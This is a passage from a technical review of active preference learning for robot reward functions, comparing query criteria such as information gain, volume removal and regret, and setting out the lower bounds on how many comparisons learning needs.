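h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p = 1/2 and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a query is

information gain = h(a) − E[h(p(A | w))]

where E is again the average over the belief. The term h(a) is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew w, because the person answers noisily. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing w, and only this part can teach the program anything about w.

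In a coin-flip query, every w gives "A" a probability of 50 percent. In a decisive query, half the belief gives "A" a probability of 95 percent and the other half gives it 5 percent. Both queries have a = 1/2, so volume removal gives both a score of one half. The coin-flip query has an information gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while the decisive query, with h(0.95) = 0.29, has a gain of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

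We get the same figure by measuring uncertainty in the belief instead of in the answer. Before the decisive query, the true w is equally likely to be in either half of the belief, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After the answer, the odds are 95 to 5, which is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

The table adds two intermediate cases and scores all four queries in three ways.

| Chance of "A" under each w | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, 2017 formula | Information gain (bits) |
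|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every w | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% for half the belief, 5% for half | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 62% for half, 38% for half | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 88% for 70% of the belief, 12% for 30% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The logistic version of volume removal ranks the lopsided query (last row) below the other three, even though that query yields about ten times as much information as the 62/38 query. The 2017 formula ranks all four in the same order as information gain, but the two aren't equivalent in general.

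When answers are error-free, p(A | w) is either 0 or 1, so the second term of the information gain is zero. The remaining term, h(a), increases with min(a, 1 − a). Volume removal and information gain therefore rank every query identically, and both are largest for an even split.

Bıyık and colleagues describe high-gain queries as easy to answer, but this holds only on average over the belief. Suppose the candidates for w on the unit circle are at 40 and 60 degrees, and the program finds a pair whose ψ has length 10 and points at 140 degrees. The probability of answering "A" is 15 percent under the first candidate and 85 percent under the second, so the query gains 0.39 bits. A person whose true w is at 50 degrees would find the trajectories equally good and have to guess. A query can therefore be useful even when the rewards are nearly equal, if the trajectories are very different, and a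 2026 theorem on the number of comparisons even supports choosing near-equal pairs.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal because it uses the same samples of w. For each sample and each answer, the program divides the answer's probability under that sample by its average probability over all samples, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. It multiplies each logarithm by the answer's probability under that sample, sums the results over the answers, and averages these sums over the samples.

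### A missing guarantee and a stopping rule

In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claim that choosing the query with the highest information gain has the same kind of greedy guarantee as volume removal. In the journal version, they say it has no such guarantee because information gain isn't adaptive submodular, meaning a question can become more informative after an earlier answer. For example, suppose 90 percent of the belief predicts "A" with certainty, and the other 10 percent is split evenly between parameters that predict "A" with certainty and parameters that predict "B" with certainty. The question's information gain is h(0.05), or 0.29 bits. If an unlikely answer to another question then rules out the 90 percent, the gain rises to one bit. Information gain does diminish on average over the possible earlier answers, but the guarantee requires it to diminish after every answer.

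Losing the theorem matters less than it seems because the guarantee for volume removal counts belief weight before Bayes' rule rescales it, which is a poor measure of learning, as the journal version notes. With a logistic likelihood, ten questions in a row that each compare a trajectory with itself would remove 99.9 percent of the volume in this sense and teach the program nothing.

Information gain also provides a natural rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty in bits, for example for the person's time, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In simulations, this rule ended the session close to the point where total information minus total penalties was highest. They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal, but it bounds the value of later questions as if the program fixed them in advance. If the program can choose the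 second question after hearing the first answer, two questions can together gain more than their combined penalties even when neither gains more than its own penalty. The rule is therefore a sensible heuristic, but it may stop too early.

### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who can't tell two trajectories apart has to guess if the only options are A and B. Bıyık and colleagues call these strict queries, and also test weak queries, which add the option "about equal". Their answer model for weak queries has a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice:

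P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | w) × P(B | w)

With δ = 0, the "about equal" option has zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person who sees two identical trajectories answers "about equal" 46 percent of the time and picks each trajectory 27 percent of the time.

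With this option, identical trajectories are no longer the best query for volume removal, but they still come close. In the expected-removal version of the score that Bıyık and colleagues use, the maximum with three answers is 0.67, when all three are equally likely, and an identical pair scores 0.64. The pair's information gain is still zero, because every w predicts the same three probabilities.

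In practice, δ is unknown and differs from person to person. When Bıyık and colleagues gave each simulated person a random δ between 0 and 2 and had the program estimate it along with w, weak queries still led to faster learning than strict ones.

### What the simulations and user studies found

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on an artificial linear system and three robot tasks: Driver, Tosser, and Fetch, in which a robot arm has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They drew 100 random weight vectors, simulated noisy answers, and chose each query from 500,000 random pairs. On all four tasks, information gain took fewer questions to bring the learned weights close to the true ones, with both strict and weak queries.

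The table gives the average number of wrong answers per run. For weak queries, the number after the slash is the average number of "about equal" answers per run.

| Task | Information gain, strict | Volume removal, strict | Information gain, weak | Volume removal, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
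| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) cites 87 percent correct answers for information gain on Driver in these experiments. That would imply about 27 questions per run and error rates of about 13 percent for information gain and 20 percent for volume removal. The difference was greatest in the early questions, when a wrong answer can misdirect later ones.

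However, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing queries at random, so its questions are not unusually easy. It avoids the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects, while still learning quickly.

Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for Driver and Tosser and 12 for Fetch, this time with a physical robot. Each participant answered 30 strict queries per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced which query. After each query, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the trajectories apart.

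Participants found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, but the difference was significant only on Driver and Tosser. On these two tasks, participants then compared two trajectories, one optimised for each method's learned weights, and significantly preferred the information-gain trajectory (p < 0.05).

These results are good evidence against volume removal with a logistic likelihood, the version Bıyık and colleagues describe and test. They don't show how the 2017 formula, which gives identical pairs the lowest score, would have done. The final preferences also reflect only 15 answers per method, far fewer than the 70 to 100 queries people needed in Bıyık and Sadigh's study. The weights were probably still rough, so the result mostly shows which method learns faster at the start.

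Easy questions can also mislead people. The journal version cites later research in which questions chosen by information gain led people to underestimate what the robot had learned.

### Starting from two candidate rewards

Volume removal and information gain score pairs of trajectories. Another approach is to pick two plausible weight vectors, plan the best behaviour for each, and ask the person which behaviour she prefers. Katz and colleagues used this approach to build a model of how air taxis land. No flight data existed, so they asked an expert which of two sets of simulated landings looked more realistic.

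Their disagreement criterion picks the two samples wᵢ and wⱼ with the highest value of

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ |wᵢ − wⱼ|

The product of the probabilities is large when the weights fit the answers so far, the distance is large when the weights differ from each other, and μ sets the balance between the two. *APReL* presents the criterion as a remedy for near-identical trajectories. Katz and colleagues used it for another reason. A search over raw control inputs can produce informative queries in which the aircraft behaves absurdly. They fixed a large reward for landing and let the expert's answers determine only the penalties for jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground, so that every aircraft in a query would land.

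Katz and colleagues also tested a method closer to a hard cut. For each pair of samples, it finds the hyperplane halfway between them. Among the hyperplanes closest to the average of all samples, it chooses the one that splits the samples most evenly, then shows the behaviours planned for that pair. They report that with this approach, a few minutes of an expert's time were enough to produce realistic landings.

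The disagreement criterion can fail because weights that are far apart don't always produce different behaviour. Wilde and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behaviour clustered around a few values because many different weights led to nearly the same drive. If two distant weight vectors have the same best trajectory, the criterion can select two identical options to show the person.

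Wilde and colleagues instead measure the difference between two candidates by regret. A path's regret under a set of weights is its cost divided by the cost of the best path, meaning the one with the lowest cost under those weights. If one candidate's best path costs 12 under another candidate's weights, and the other candidate's own best path costs 10, the regret is 1.2. If two candidates have the same best path, the regret is 1, the minimum. The program adds the regrets in both directions, multiplies the sum by both candidates' probabilities, and shows the best paths for the pair with the highest result.

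They compared this method with information gain over ten questions and 200 simulated runs per task, and measured how much worse the learned path was than the best one.

- On Driver, with four features, the methods did about equally well. Information gain learned more accurate weights, but this didn't lead to better driving.
- On a version of Driver with additional features, such as lateral acceleration and minimum speed, three quarters of the regret runs were very close to the best path after eight questions. After ten questions, information gain had a median error of about 5 percent, and its upper quartile reached 20 percent.
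- On a navigation task with 19 weights, nearly all the regret runs found the best path within five questions. The median error for information gain fell to zero only at the eighth question, and its mean was still about 15 percent.

Regret also produced easier questions, even though its formula does not account for noise in the answers. On Driver, the simulated person's average probability of answering correctly was 94 percent with regret and 84 percent with information gain. On the extended version, the averages were 96 and 92 percent, and on the navigation task both were 99 percent. Two paths with high mutual regret differ greatly in cost, so the better one is usually obvious.

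Wilde and colleagues didn't test the method with people, and path error is the very quantity their criterion is designed to reduce. They do give an independent reason to care about it. In new driving scenarios, the error of the learned path correlated strongly with the path error in training (0.92), but only weakly with the error in the weights (0.28). This relationship doesn't hold when the features are local. In the navigation task, where each area of the building has its own weight, neither kind of error predicted performance on a new route.

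*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern for a learner that asks an expert what to do in particular states instead of asking for trajectory comparisons. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting points, questions aimed at reducing regret led to an error-free policy by step 50, while questions aimed at learning the reward lagged behind. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two did about equally well. This is probably because an agent with only two starting points never visits much of the grid, so learning the rewards there wastes questions.

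### Ignoring differences that don't matter

Regret queries require a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and this planning is often the hardest part of a robotics problem. They are also designed to find a single best behaviour, whereas some applications need a reward that ranks all behaviours correctly. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify what counts as a difference between rewards.

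The designer supplies an alignment function f(w, w′), which is high when two parameter vectors are equivalent for the purpose at hand. If the belief has narrowed to vectors that are all equivalent, any of them will do. The program therefore picks the query that maximises

E over answers [ E over w, w′ [ f(w, w′) ] ]

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the belief after the answer. Computed directly, this would require new samples for every possible answer to every candidate query. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by rewriting it in terms of the current belief:

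sum over answers q of E[ p(q | w) p(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E[ p(q | w) ]

One set of samples is then enough to score all the candidates.

For example, suppose a commuter weighs minutes saved, dollars saved and time on a ferry when she chooses a route, and her new city has no ferries. The weights (0.4, 1, 2) and (0.4, 1, −2) give ferry time opposite values but rank every route in the city identically, so no choice she makes there can distinguish them, and there is no need to distinguish them.

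Suppose the belief is evenly split on whether she likes ferries and, independently, on whether she values a minute at 40 cents or at 10. For a ferry question from her old city, the probability of a particular answer is 95 percent under one view of ferries and 5 percent under the other. For a question about time and money, the probabilities under the two values of a minute are 90 and 10 percent. The ferry question has the higher information gain, 0.71 bits against 0.53. Now let f be 1 if two vectors rank the new city's routes identically and 0 otherwise, and suppose the ranking there depends on which value of a minute she holds but not on whether she likes ferries. Two random draws from the belief agree half the time. They still agree half the time after the ferry question, but 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time after the question about time and money, so the program asks about time and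 money.

Information gain is itself a special case, with the logarithm of the updated belief at w in place of f. Ellis and colleagues test three other choices:

- *Log-likelihood* checks whether each reward predicts the answers that the other would give.
- *EPIC distance* compares two rewards after removing differences that can't change the best policy.
- *ρ-projection* compares the probabilities that two rewards assign to a fixed list of trajectories, where higher-reward trajectories are more probable.

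In all their experiments, the program learned a reward by asking questions in one setting and then used it in another. The first experiment was an artificial problem with 15 features, most of which had a different distribution in the new setting. The second was a feeding task, where the program learned where a patient wanted the spoon by showing movements of one model of robot arm, then applied the reward to a different model. In the third, the program learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The alignment-based queries outperformed information gain on every task and measure reported, by up to 85 percent.

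The comments were real, but the preferences were simulated in all three experiments, and the tests favour the new method because information gain had no access to the target setting. The tests show that knowing where the reward will be used is valuable and that information gain can't use this knowledge, but they don't show that the new method is better when the training and target settings are the same. The f that matches the goal also isn't always the best one for choosing queries. On the writing task, queries chosen by log-likelihood did better than those chosen by ρ-projection even when ρ-projection was the measure of success.

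A much more accurate estimate of the reward can yield only a slightly better policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduces CRED, which varies the environment to generate more informative comparisons. With ten simulated users, its queries had a higher information gain than those of the baselines during the first ten rounds. CRED reduced the error in the learned reward by 84 percent on a grid world and 97 percent on street maps, relative to the best baseline. But the accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only 5 percentage points on the grid world and 1 on the street maps. Policy accuracy on the street maps had little room to improve because the reward strongly favoured reaching the goal, so it was already 90 percent before the first question.

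*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still calls information gain the state of the art for rewards with few parameters. For neural networks, it describes ensemble disagreement as the most common choice. This method trains several reward models and picks the pair of trajectories on which their predicted winners differ most, and it has the same weakness as volume removal. If ten models split five against five, the pair gets the highest possible score, even if each model gives its predicted winner only a 51 percent chance. Information gain would score that pair close to zero, but computing it requires samples from the belief, which are hard to draw when the reward has thousands of parameters.

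## How many comparisons the exact answer needs

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, so every method needs some minimum number of comparisons, however well it chooses its questions and however much computing power it uses.

### One bit per answer

Suppose a program has to find d free parameters, each to within a fraction ε of its original range. If it divides every range into 1/ε equal intervals, the hypothesis space splits into (1/ε)ᵈ cells, and the program has to find the cell that contains the true parameters. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons have at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and the program can reach only one conclusion per sequence. It can be sure of finding the right cell only if

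2ᵏ ≥ (1/ε)ᵈ, which is the same as k ≥ d log₂(1/ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 66 comparisons. The first section gave the same number for perfect halvings, and the counting argument shows that no other series of questions can guarantee this precision with fewer.

A single answer can give more than one bit. If a question splits the feasible set into a quarter and three quarters, and the true parameters are in the quarter, the answer gives two bits. But this happens only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the answer gives 0.4 bits, so the average is 0.8. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that no rule for choosing questions can average more than one bit per answer if whoever applies it doesn't know the true reward. The limit is higher for questions with more options, so a choice among four trajectories can average up to two bits.

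The program only gets this logarithmic growth if it chooses its questions well. With random comparisons on the circle, as in the first section, ten times the precision takes about ten times as many questions. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove a similar rate for a related problem. Their program estimates the parameters of a probability distribution from n random samples, each with an error-free label of "good" or "bad", and removes all parameters that contradict a label. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the usual statistical rate of 1/√n, because the samples closest to the boundary between good and bad tightly constrain the parameters. They credit earlier work with finding the same speed-up for error-free preferences.

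The speed-up requires hard cuts. When Jourdan and Flammarion fit a logistic model to the same error-free labels, the estimate generally converged at the slower rate, and in some cases it converged to the wrong parameters. Making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many comparisons at the 1/√n rate, and ten times as many with random questions and hard cuts. A program that chooses its questions and gets error-free answers needs only about 3.3 more comparisons per free parameter.

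### What noise adds

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, analyze what happens when people make mistakes. They represent items, such as dishes, and a person's taste as points in a d-dimensional space. Similar items are close together, and the person tends to prefer whichever of two items is closer to their taste. The boundary between the two answers is the hyperplane halfway between the items. Unlike the boundary for a linear reward, it doesn't have to pass through the origin. The chance of each answer follows a logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

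If the belief starts out uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, then after i answers the mean squared error of any estimate, under any strategy, is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

Taking the square root shows that d more comparisons can at best halve this minimum error.

Canal and colleagues then analyse a strategy that comes close to this limit when answers are reliable. It picks a hyperplane for which both answers are equally likely, and places it across the direction in which the belief is widest. The expected number of comparisons is at most on the order of

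d log(1/ε) + (d² / (εκ²)) log(1/ε)

Here κ measures how reliable the answers are, and ε is the target for the belief's volume, expressed as a typical variance per direction. The first term matches the minimum number of comparisons for any strategy. The second is the number of extra comparisons needed because of noise, and it disappears as the answers become perfectly reliable.

The number of extra comparisons that noise requires grows quickly as ε shrinks, because ε is in the denominator. As the belief narrows, the remaining candidates increasingly agree about how likely each answer is, so the answer does less to separate them. If "A" has a 62 percent chance under half the belief and a 38 percent chance under the other half, the answer yields 0.04 bits. When the belief has narrowed and the chances are 56 and 44 percent, it yields only 0.01. Halving the disagreement divides the information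 by four, so the program soon learns far less than one bit per answer.

The lower bound has no such noise term. Canal and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness of their proof, since noise should limit every strategy. If they are right, the one-bit count is far too low when answers are noisy and the required precision is high.

They also propose a strategy that takes less computation, which cuts through the mean of the belief. While the belief is wide compared with the noise, each answer has a roughly 37 to 63 percent chance, so the question yields at least about 0.95 bits. In simulations with 10,000 foods and 80 comparisons, both strategies did about as well as choosing questions by information gain, and clearly better than random questions and two older methods that ignored noise when choosing questions.

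### A small volume can hide a large error

The bound on the number of comparisons concerns the volume of the belief, but a belief can have a small volume and still leave a large error. Suppose two weights each lie between 0 and 1, so the feasible set is a square. A program asks 14 questions, and each answer halves the area. If all 14 questions concern the first weight, the feasible set becomes a strip 1 long and 0.00006 wide. If the questions alternate between the weights, the set becomes a square with sides of 0.008. Both sets have the same area and took 14 bits, but the typical error is about 90 times as large for the strip, because the answers that produced it gave no information about the second weight.

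Canal and colleagues express this as an inequality. The mean squared error is the sum of the belief's variances along its d axes, and this sum is at least d times the geometric mean of the variances. The geometric mean measures the belief's volume, so a small error requires a small volume. The two sides are equal only if the belief is equally wide in every direction, so a small volume does not guarantee a small error.

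With error-free answers, neither volume removal nor information gain prevents long, thin feasible sets, because both give every even split the same score regardless of its direction. Cutting across the widest direction is a sensible remedy, and it worked well in the food simulations. However, Canal and colleagues don't prove that it keeps the belief from becoming elongated, and they leave a bound on the error to future work. The remedy also works only if the environment offers a comparison in that direction. Some guarantees, including one for neural-network rewards, avoid the problem by limiting wrong predictions instead of errors in the parameters.

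### Recovering a table of rewards

Success can also mean finding a reward that ranks every pair of trajectories correctly. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, calculate how many comparisons this takes with S states, A actions and H stages. The reward is a table with one number between 0 and Rmax for each state and action at each stage. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of the entries it uses, one per stage.

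This is a linear reward with one weight per entry. Each component of the feature difference ψ is 1 if only the first trajectory uses that entry, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. With 5 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, there are 20 entries per stage and 200 in total.

The problem stays manageable because a trajectory's value is a sum of entries. If a trajectory could have any value, the program would have to include each of the 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) trajectories in at least one comparison.

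The compatible reward set contains every table that predicts the same preferences as the true one for all pairs of trajectories, so comparisons can't tell these tables apart. With error-free answers, the set includes every positive multiple of the true table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scale affects the predicted preferences, so within each stage a compatible table can differ from the true one only by a constant added to all the entries. A query set is sufficient if its answers shrink the feasible set to exactly the compatible set.

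Drago and colleagues measure the remaining error by the Hausdorff distance between the feasible set and the compatible set. The distance between two tables is their largest difference in any single entry. For each feasible table, we find the distance to the nearest compatible table, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances. The full definition also measures from the compatible set to the feasible set, but that distance is always zero here because every compatible table is feasible.

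### Sorting the entries with error-free answers

Two trajectories that differ at only one stage reveal which of two entries is larger. If the program has to fix all its questions in advance, it must ask about every pair of entries at every stage, which takes at least

HSA(SA − 1)/2 = 10 × 20 × 19 / 2 = 1,900 comparisons

It can't skip any pair, because the two entries might be neighbours in the true order, and comparing neighbours only with other entries would never show which of the two is larger.

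If the program can use earlier answers, it can skip many pairs. Once the answers show that a beats b and b beats c, it doesn't need to compare a with c. Each stage then amounts to sorting SA entries, and Drago and colleagues use the known limit on sorting to show that all H stages together take on the order of HSA log₂(SA) comparisons. In the example, the twenty entries at each stage have 20! possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain. Each stage therefore needs about log₂(20!) = 61 comparisons, and ten stages need about 611.

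A simple sorting method gets close to this. The program adds entries to a sorted list one at a time. It compares each new entry with the middle entry of the list, then with the middle entry of the half where the new one belongs, and so on until it finds the right place. This takes at most 69 comparisons per stage, or 690 in total.

But sorting each stage is not enough to rank all trajectories. Suppose trajectory A has the better entry at stage 1 and trajectory B has the better entry at stage 2. The order within each stage doesn't show which advantage is larger, so the program needs further comparisons that weigh a gain at one stage against a loss at another. Therefore 1,900 and 611 are minimums, and the theorems don't give a number that would be enough.

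### Leaving out one comparison

Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out even one comparison can cause the largest possible error. For each comparison in any sufficient query set with no redundant comparisons, there is a problem where omitting it raises the Hausdorff distance from zero to its maximum, which they put at Rmax.

The proof concerns two trajectories that are neighbours in the true order. If the program never compares them, both orders of the pair remain feasible, so one feasible table can give nearly all the reward to the first trajectory and another can give nearly all of it to the second.

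The figure of Rmax appears to be twice what it should be. The proof measures the distance between those two tables, but the definition requires the distance to the nearest compatible table. Error-free answers don't depend on the size of a difference, so a table whose entries are all very close to Rmax/2 and differ slightly in the right order is also compatible. No table with entries between 0 and Rmax can be further than about Rmax/2 from it. The maximum is therefore Rmax/2, and the feasible set is already that far from the compatible set before the first question. The conclusion still holds, and by this measure having all but one of the necessary answers can be no better than having none.

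This result depends as much on the measure as on the missing answer. If 20 entries are evenly spaced, neighbours differ by only about 5 percent of Rmax, so confusing two of them would lose the agent little reward at that stage. The Hausdorff distance is still large because it is set by the feasible table that exaggerates the mistake the most. A regret measure, like those in the previous section, would count only the reward the agent loses by acting on the wrong table. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good policy usually takes fewer comparisons, but they want a reward that is accurate everywhere so that it still works if the environment or the agent changes.

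### Learning reward gaps from noisy answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who sometimes picks the worse trajectory reveals more than one who never does, because her error rate shows how much better the other trajectory is as well as which one is better. If she picks trajectory A over trajectory B 73 percent of the time, A's reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

If the program could observe these probabilities directly, each comparison would give the exact gap between two entries. The program would need only SA − 1 gaps to link all the entries of a stage, and these gaps would also determine the trade-offs between stages.

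| What the program observes | When it chooses the questions | Minimum number | S = 5, A = 4, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free answers | All in advance | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 1,900 |
| Error-free answers | One at a time | H log₂((SA)!) | about 611 |
| Exact preference probabilities | All in advance | H(SA − 1) | 190 |

In practice, the program gets one answer at a time, so it has to repeat each question to estimate the probability. The number of repetitions depends on which pairs it uses to link the entries. Drago and colleagues rate a set of pairs by its index V, the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the set, where p is the chance of preferring the first trajectory in a pair. V reaches its maximum of 1/4 when every p is one half.

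For example, suppose four entries have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the program compares each entry with the next, all the gaps are 1, every p is 0.73, and V is 0.20. If it compares every entry with the lowest, the largest gap is 3, its p is 0.95, and V is 0.05. The best set of comparisons is always a chain, which compares each entry with its neighbour in order of reward.

For a known chain, the number of answers needed is at most on the order of

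S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. This leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that Rmax isn't much larger than SA.

The program doesn't know the best chain at the start, because finding it requires knowing the order of the rewards. Successive query elimination searches for it as follows, one stage at a time:

1. List every pair of entries.
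2. Ask about each remaining pair once. Use all the answers so far to update an upper and a lower bound on its p(1 − p).
3. Find the set of linking pairs with the highest index according to the lower bounds. To do this, treat the entries as points and the pairs as lines between them. Delete lines in order from the lowest value to the highest, but keep any line whose removal would cut off some points from the rest.
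4. For each pair outside that set, use the upper bounds to calculate the highest index that any set containing the pair could have. If this is lower than the index from step 3, discard the pair.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when only SA − 1 pairs remain, or when the highest index according to the upper bounds is at most 1 + λ times the highest index according to the lower bounds.

Pairs that are nearly as good as those in the best chain take many answers to rule out. If including a pair lowers the best possible index by Δ, discarding it takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² answers. The tolerance λ caps the number for each pair at the order of (2 + λ)² ln(1/δ)/(λ²V*²), where V* is the index of the best chain. With a suitable λ, finding a good chain and then estimating the gaps takes as many answers, up to logarithmic factors, as a program would need if it knew the best chain from the start.

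Drago and colleagues tested this on small random tables with simulated answers. With three states, three actions and Rmax = 1, the search stopped after an average of 342 rounds at λ = 1 and 4,300 rounds at λ = 0.1. With Rmax = 5, where more of the answers are nearly certain, it took 4,560 and 191,250 rounds, respectively. The stricter tolerance barely improved the chain. With Rmax = 5, the index at λ = 1 was within 0.002 of the best possible at every stage.

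These numbers require far more answers than a person could give. Nine entries form 36 pairs, so even 342 rounds can take about 12,000 answers for a single stage. The bound is also very conservative. On the same small tables, policies based on the learned rewards lost less than 0.2 percent of the best possible value, even at the loosest error setting tested.

### Why near-ties come out best, and when they don't

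The best chain compares entries with similar rewards, so by the theorem the best questions are those a person answers almost at random. This seems to contradict the previous section, where volume removal performed badly because it chose such questions.

This is because the program converts each probability into a reward gap, and when an answer is nearly certain, a small error in its probability produces a large error in the gap. If the estimate of p is off by 0.01, the gap is off by 0.04 when the true p is 0.50 and by about 0.2 when it is 0.95.

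The bound exaggerates this effect because it uses the same uncertainty in the estimate of p for every p, although the estimate varies less when p is close to 0 or 1. With this taken into account, a pair with p = 0.95 needs about 5 times as many repetitions as a pair with p = 0.50, while the V² in the bound implies 28 times.

Near-ties are useful here only if they link different entries. Comparing a trajectory with itself also gives p = 0.50, but it gives no information about any gap, so it can't be part of a chain. Computing the log-odds also requires an accurate probability, so the theorem depends on asking the same question many times, whereas information gain scores a single answer.

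The result also relies on ψ having a fixed length. Drago and colleagues allow only components of −1, 0 and 1, so the program can't magnify a small gap as it can in many robotics tasks. Suppose a commuter gives each minute saved a weight of 0.1 and compares two routes that differ only in travel time. She picks the faster route 52 percent of the time if it saves one minute, and 73 percent of the time if it saves 10. The one-minute question is closer to a tie, but estimating her weight equally well with it would take about 79 times as many answers. The advice to choose near-ties can therefore be badly wrong for a linear reward with adjustable trajectories.

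Even at p = 0.50, it takes about 400 answers to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.1, so the 190 links in the example need about 76,000 answers. A person who sees the same pair 400 times is likely to remember her earlier choice and repeat it, in which case the repetitions add no information. She may also miss very small differences. If 20 entries are each 0.05 above the last and she can't perceive a gap that small, every link in the chain looks like a tie to her. The program would then rate all the entries as equal, even though the highest and lowest differ by 0.95.

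Drago and colleagues suggest that the preference for near-ties may reveal a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. Their theorem is sound for independent, repeatable answers, but it doesn't outweigh the user studies in which people found information-gain questions easier. The theorem also assumes that the program can construct any trajectory, which Drago and colleagues list as a limitation.

### When the teacher picks the comparisons

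The one-bit limit doesn't apply to a teacher who knows the reward and chooses the comparisons. Suppose the true w on the unit circle is at 50 degrees. The teacher can use one comparison to rule out the half circle just below 49 degrees and another to rule out the half circle just above 51, which leaves an arc of 2 degrees. A learner who doesn't know w needs eight comparisons to guarantee an arc that small.

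The counting argument fails because a different reward would lead the teacher to choose different pairs, so k comparisons can have far more than 2ᵏ outcomes. With n weights, n comparisons are enough for any precision, provided the environment contains the right pairs. Those pairs are also near-ties. Each ψ in the example is at 89 degrees to w, so the teacher has to know the reward very accurately to answer correctly.

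Real environments offer only some of these pairs, so the teacher has to choose among those. In 2019, Brown and Niekum treated this as a set-cover problem for demonstrations in a single environment. Each demonstration imposes some constraints on the weights, and the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that together impose all the necessary constraints. The usual approximation is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the demonstration imposing the most new constraints.

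Larian and colleagues extend this approach to several environments and to other kinds of feedback. With a correction, the person changes the robot's trajectory, and the new version counts as better than the original. With an emergency stop, staying where the robot halted counts as better than carrying on. Both are comparisons, but they limit which trajectories the person can compare. A corrected trajectory starts at the same point as the original, and a stop only gives information about features that occur along that trajectory.

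Unlimited comparisons therefore leave a feasible set at least as small as unlimited corrections or stops do. Larian and colleagues state that the set is strictly smaller, but they have to assume that some comparison adds a constraint the other feedback doesn't imply. That is true in many environments, but their proof doesn't show it for all of them.

Demonstrations have the advantage when there are few answers. In the small grid world, a single demonstration left a narrow feasible set, and more demonstrations changed it little. Comparisons were much less precise at first but matched demonstrations after 15 to 20. Corrections and stops still left wide sets after 20.

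Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm first picks environments that together make all the constraints available, then picks feedback within them. They ran it on 50 versions of a grid world and 50 of a world with lava, keeping a fifth of each for testing. For every kind of feedback, the algorithm produced rewards with zero regret on the unseen grid worlds and almost none on the unseen lava worlds. Feedback sampled uniformly with the same budget led to noticeably more regret.

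The table shows the average number of environments each method used.

| Feedback | Grid world, chosen | Grid world, uniform | Lava world, chosen | Lava world, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

For comparisons, the two methods used almost the same number of environments, so the benefit came mainly from choosing the right environments and pairs. Under uniform sampling in the lava world, emergency stops even outperformed comparisons, because stops tend to come just before the robot enters the lava, a situation that random comparisons rarely cover.

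These results show how much a perfect teacher can achieve. The simulated teacher knew the exact weights and never made a mistake. The baseline was uniform sampling, not a learner that chooses its own questions.

### A teacher who has to guess what the learner knows

Mirenzi and Admoni compare a teacher with an active learner. The simulated learner in the first section needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature. A teacher who always chose the pair that removed the most candidates reached the same alignment with about 0.8. For 30 features, that is about 24 comparisons instead of 48.

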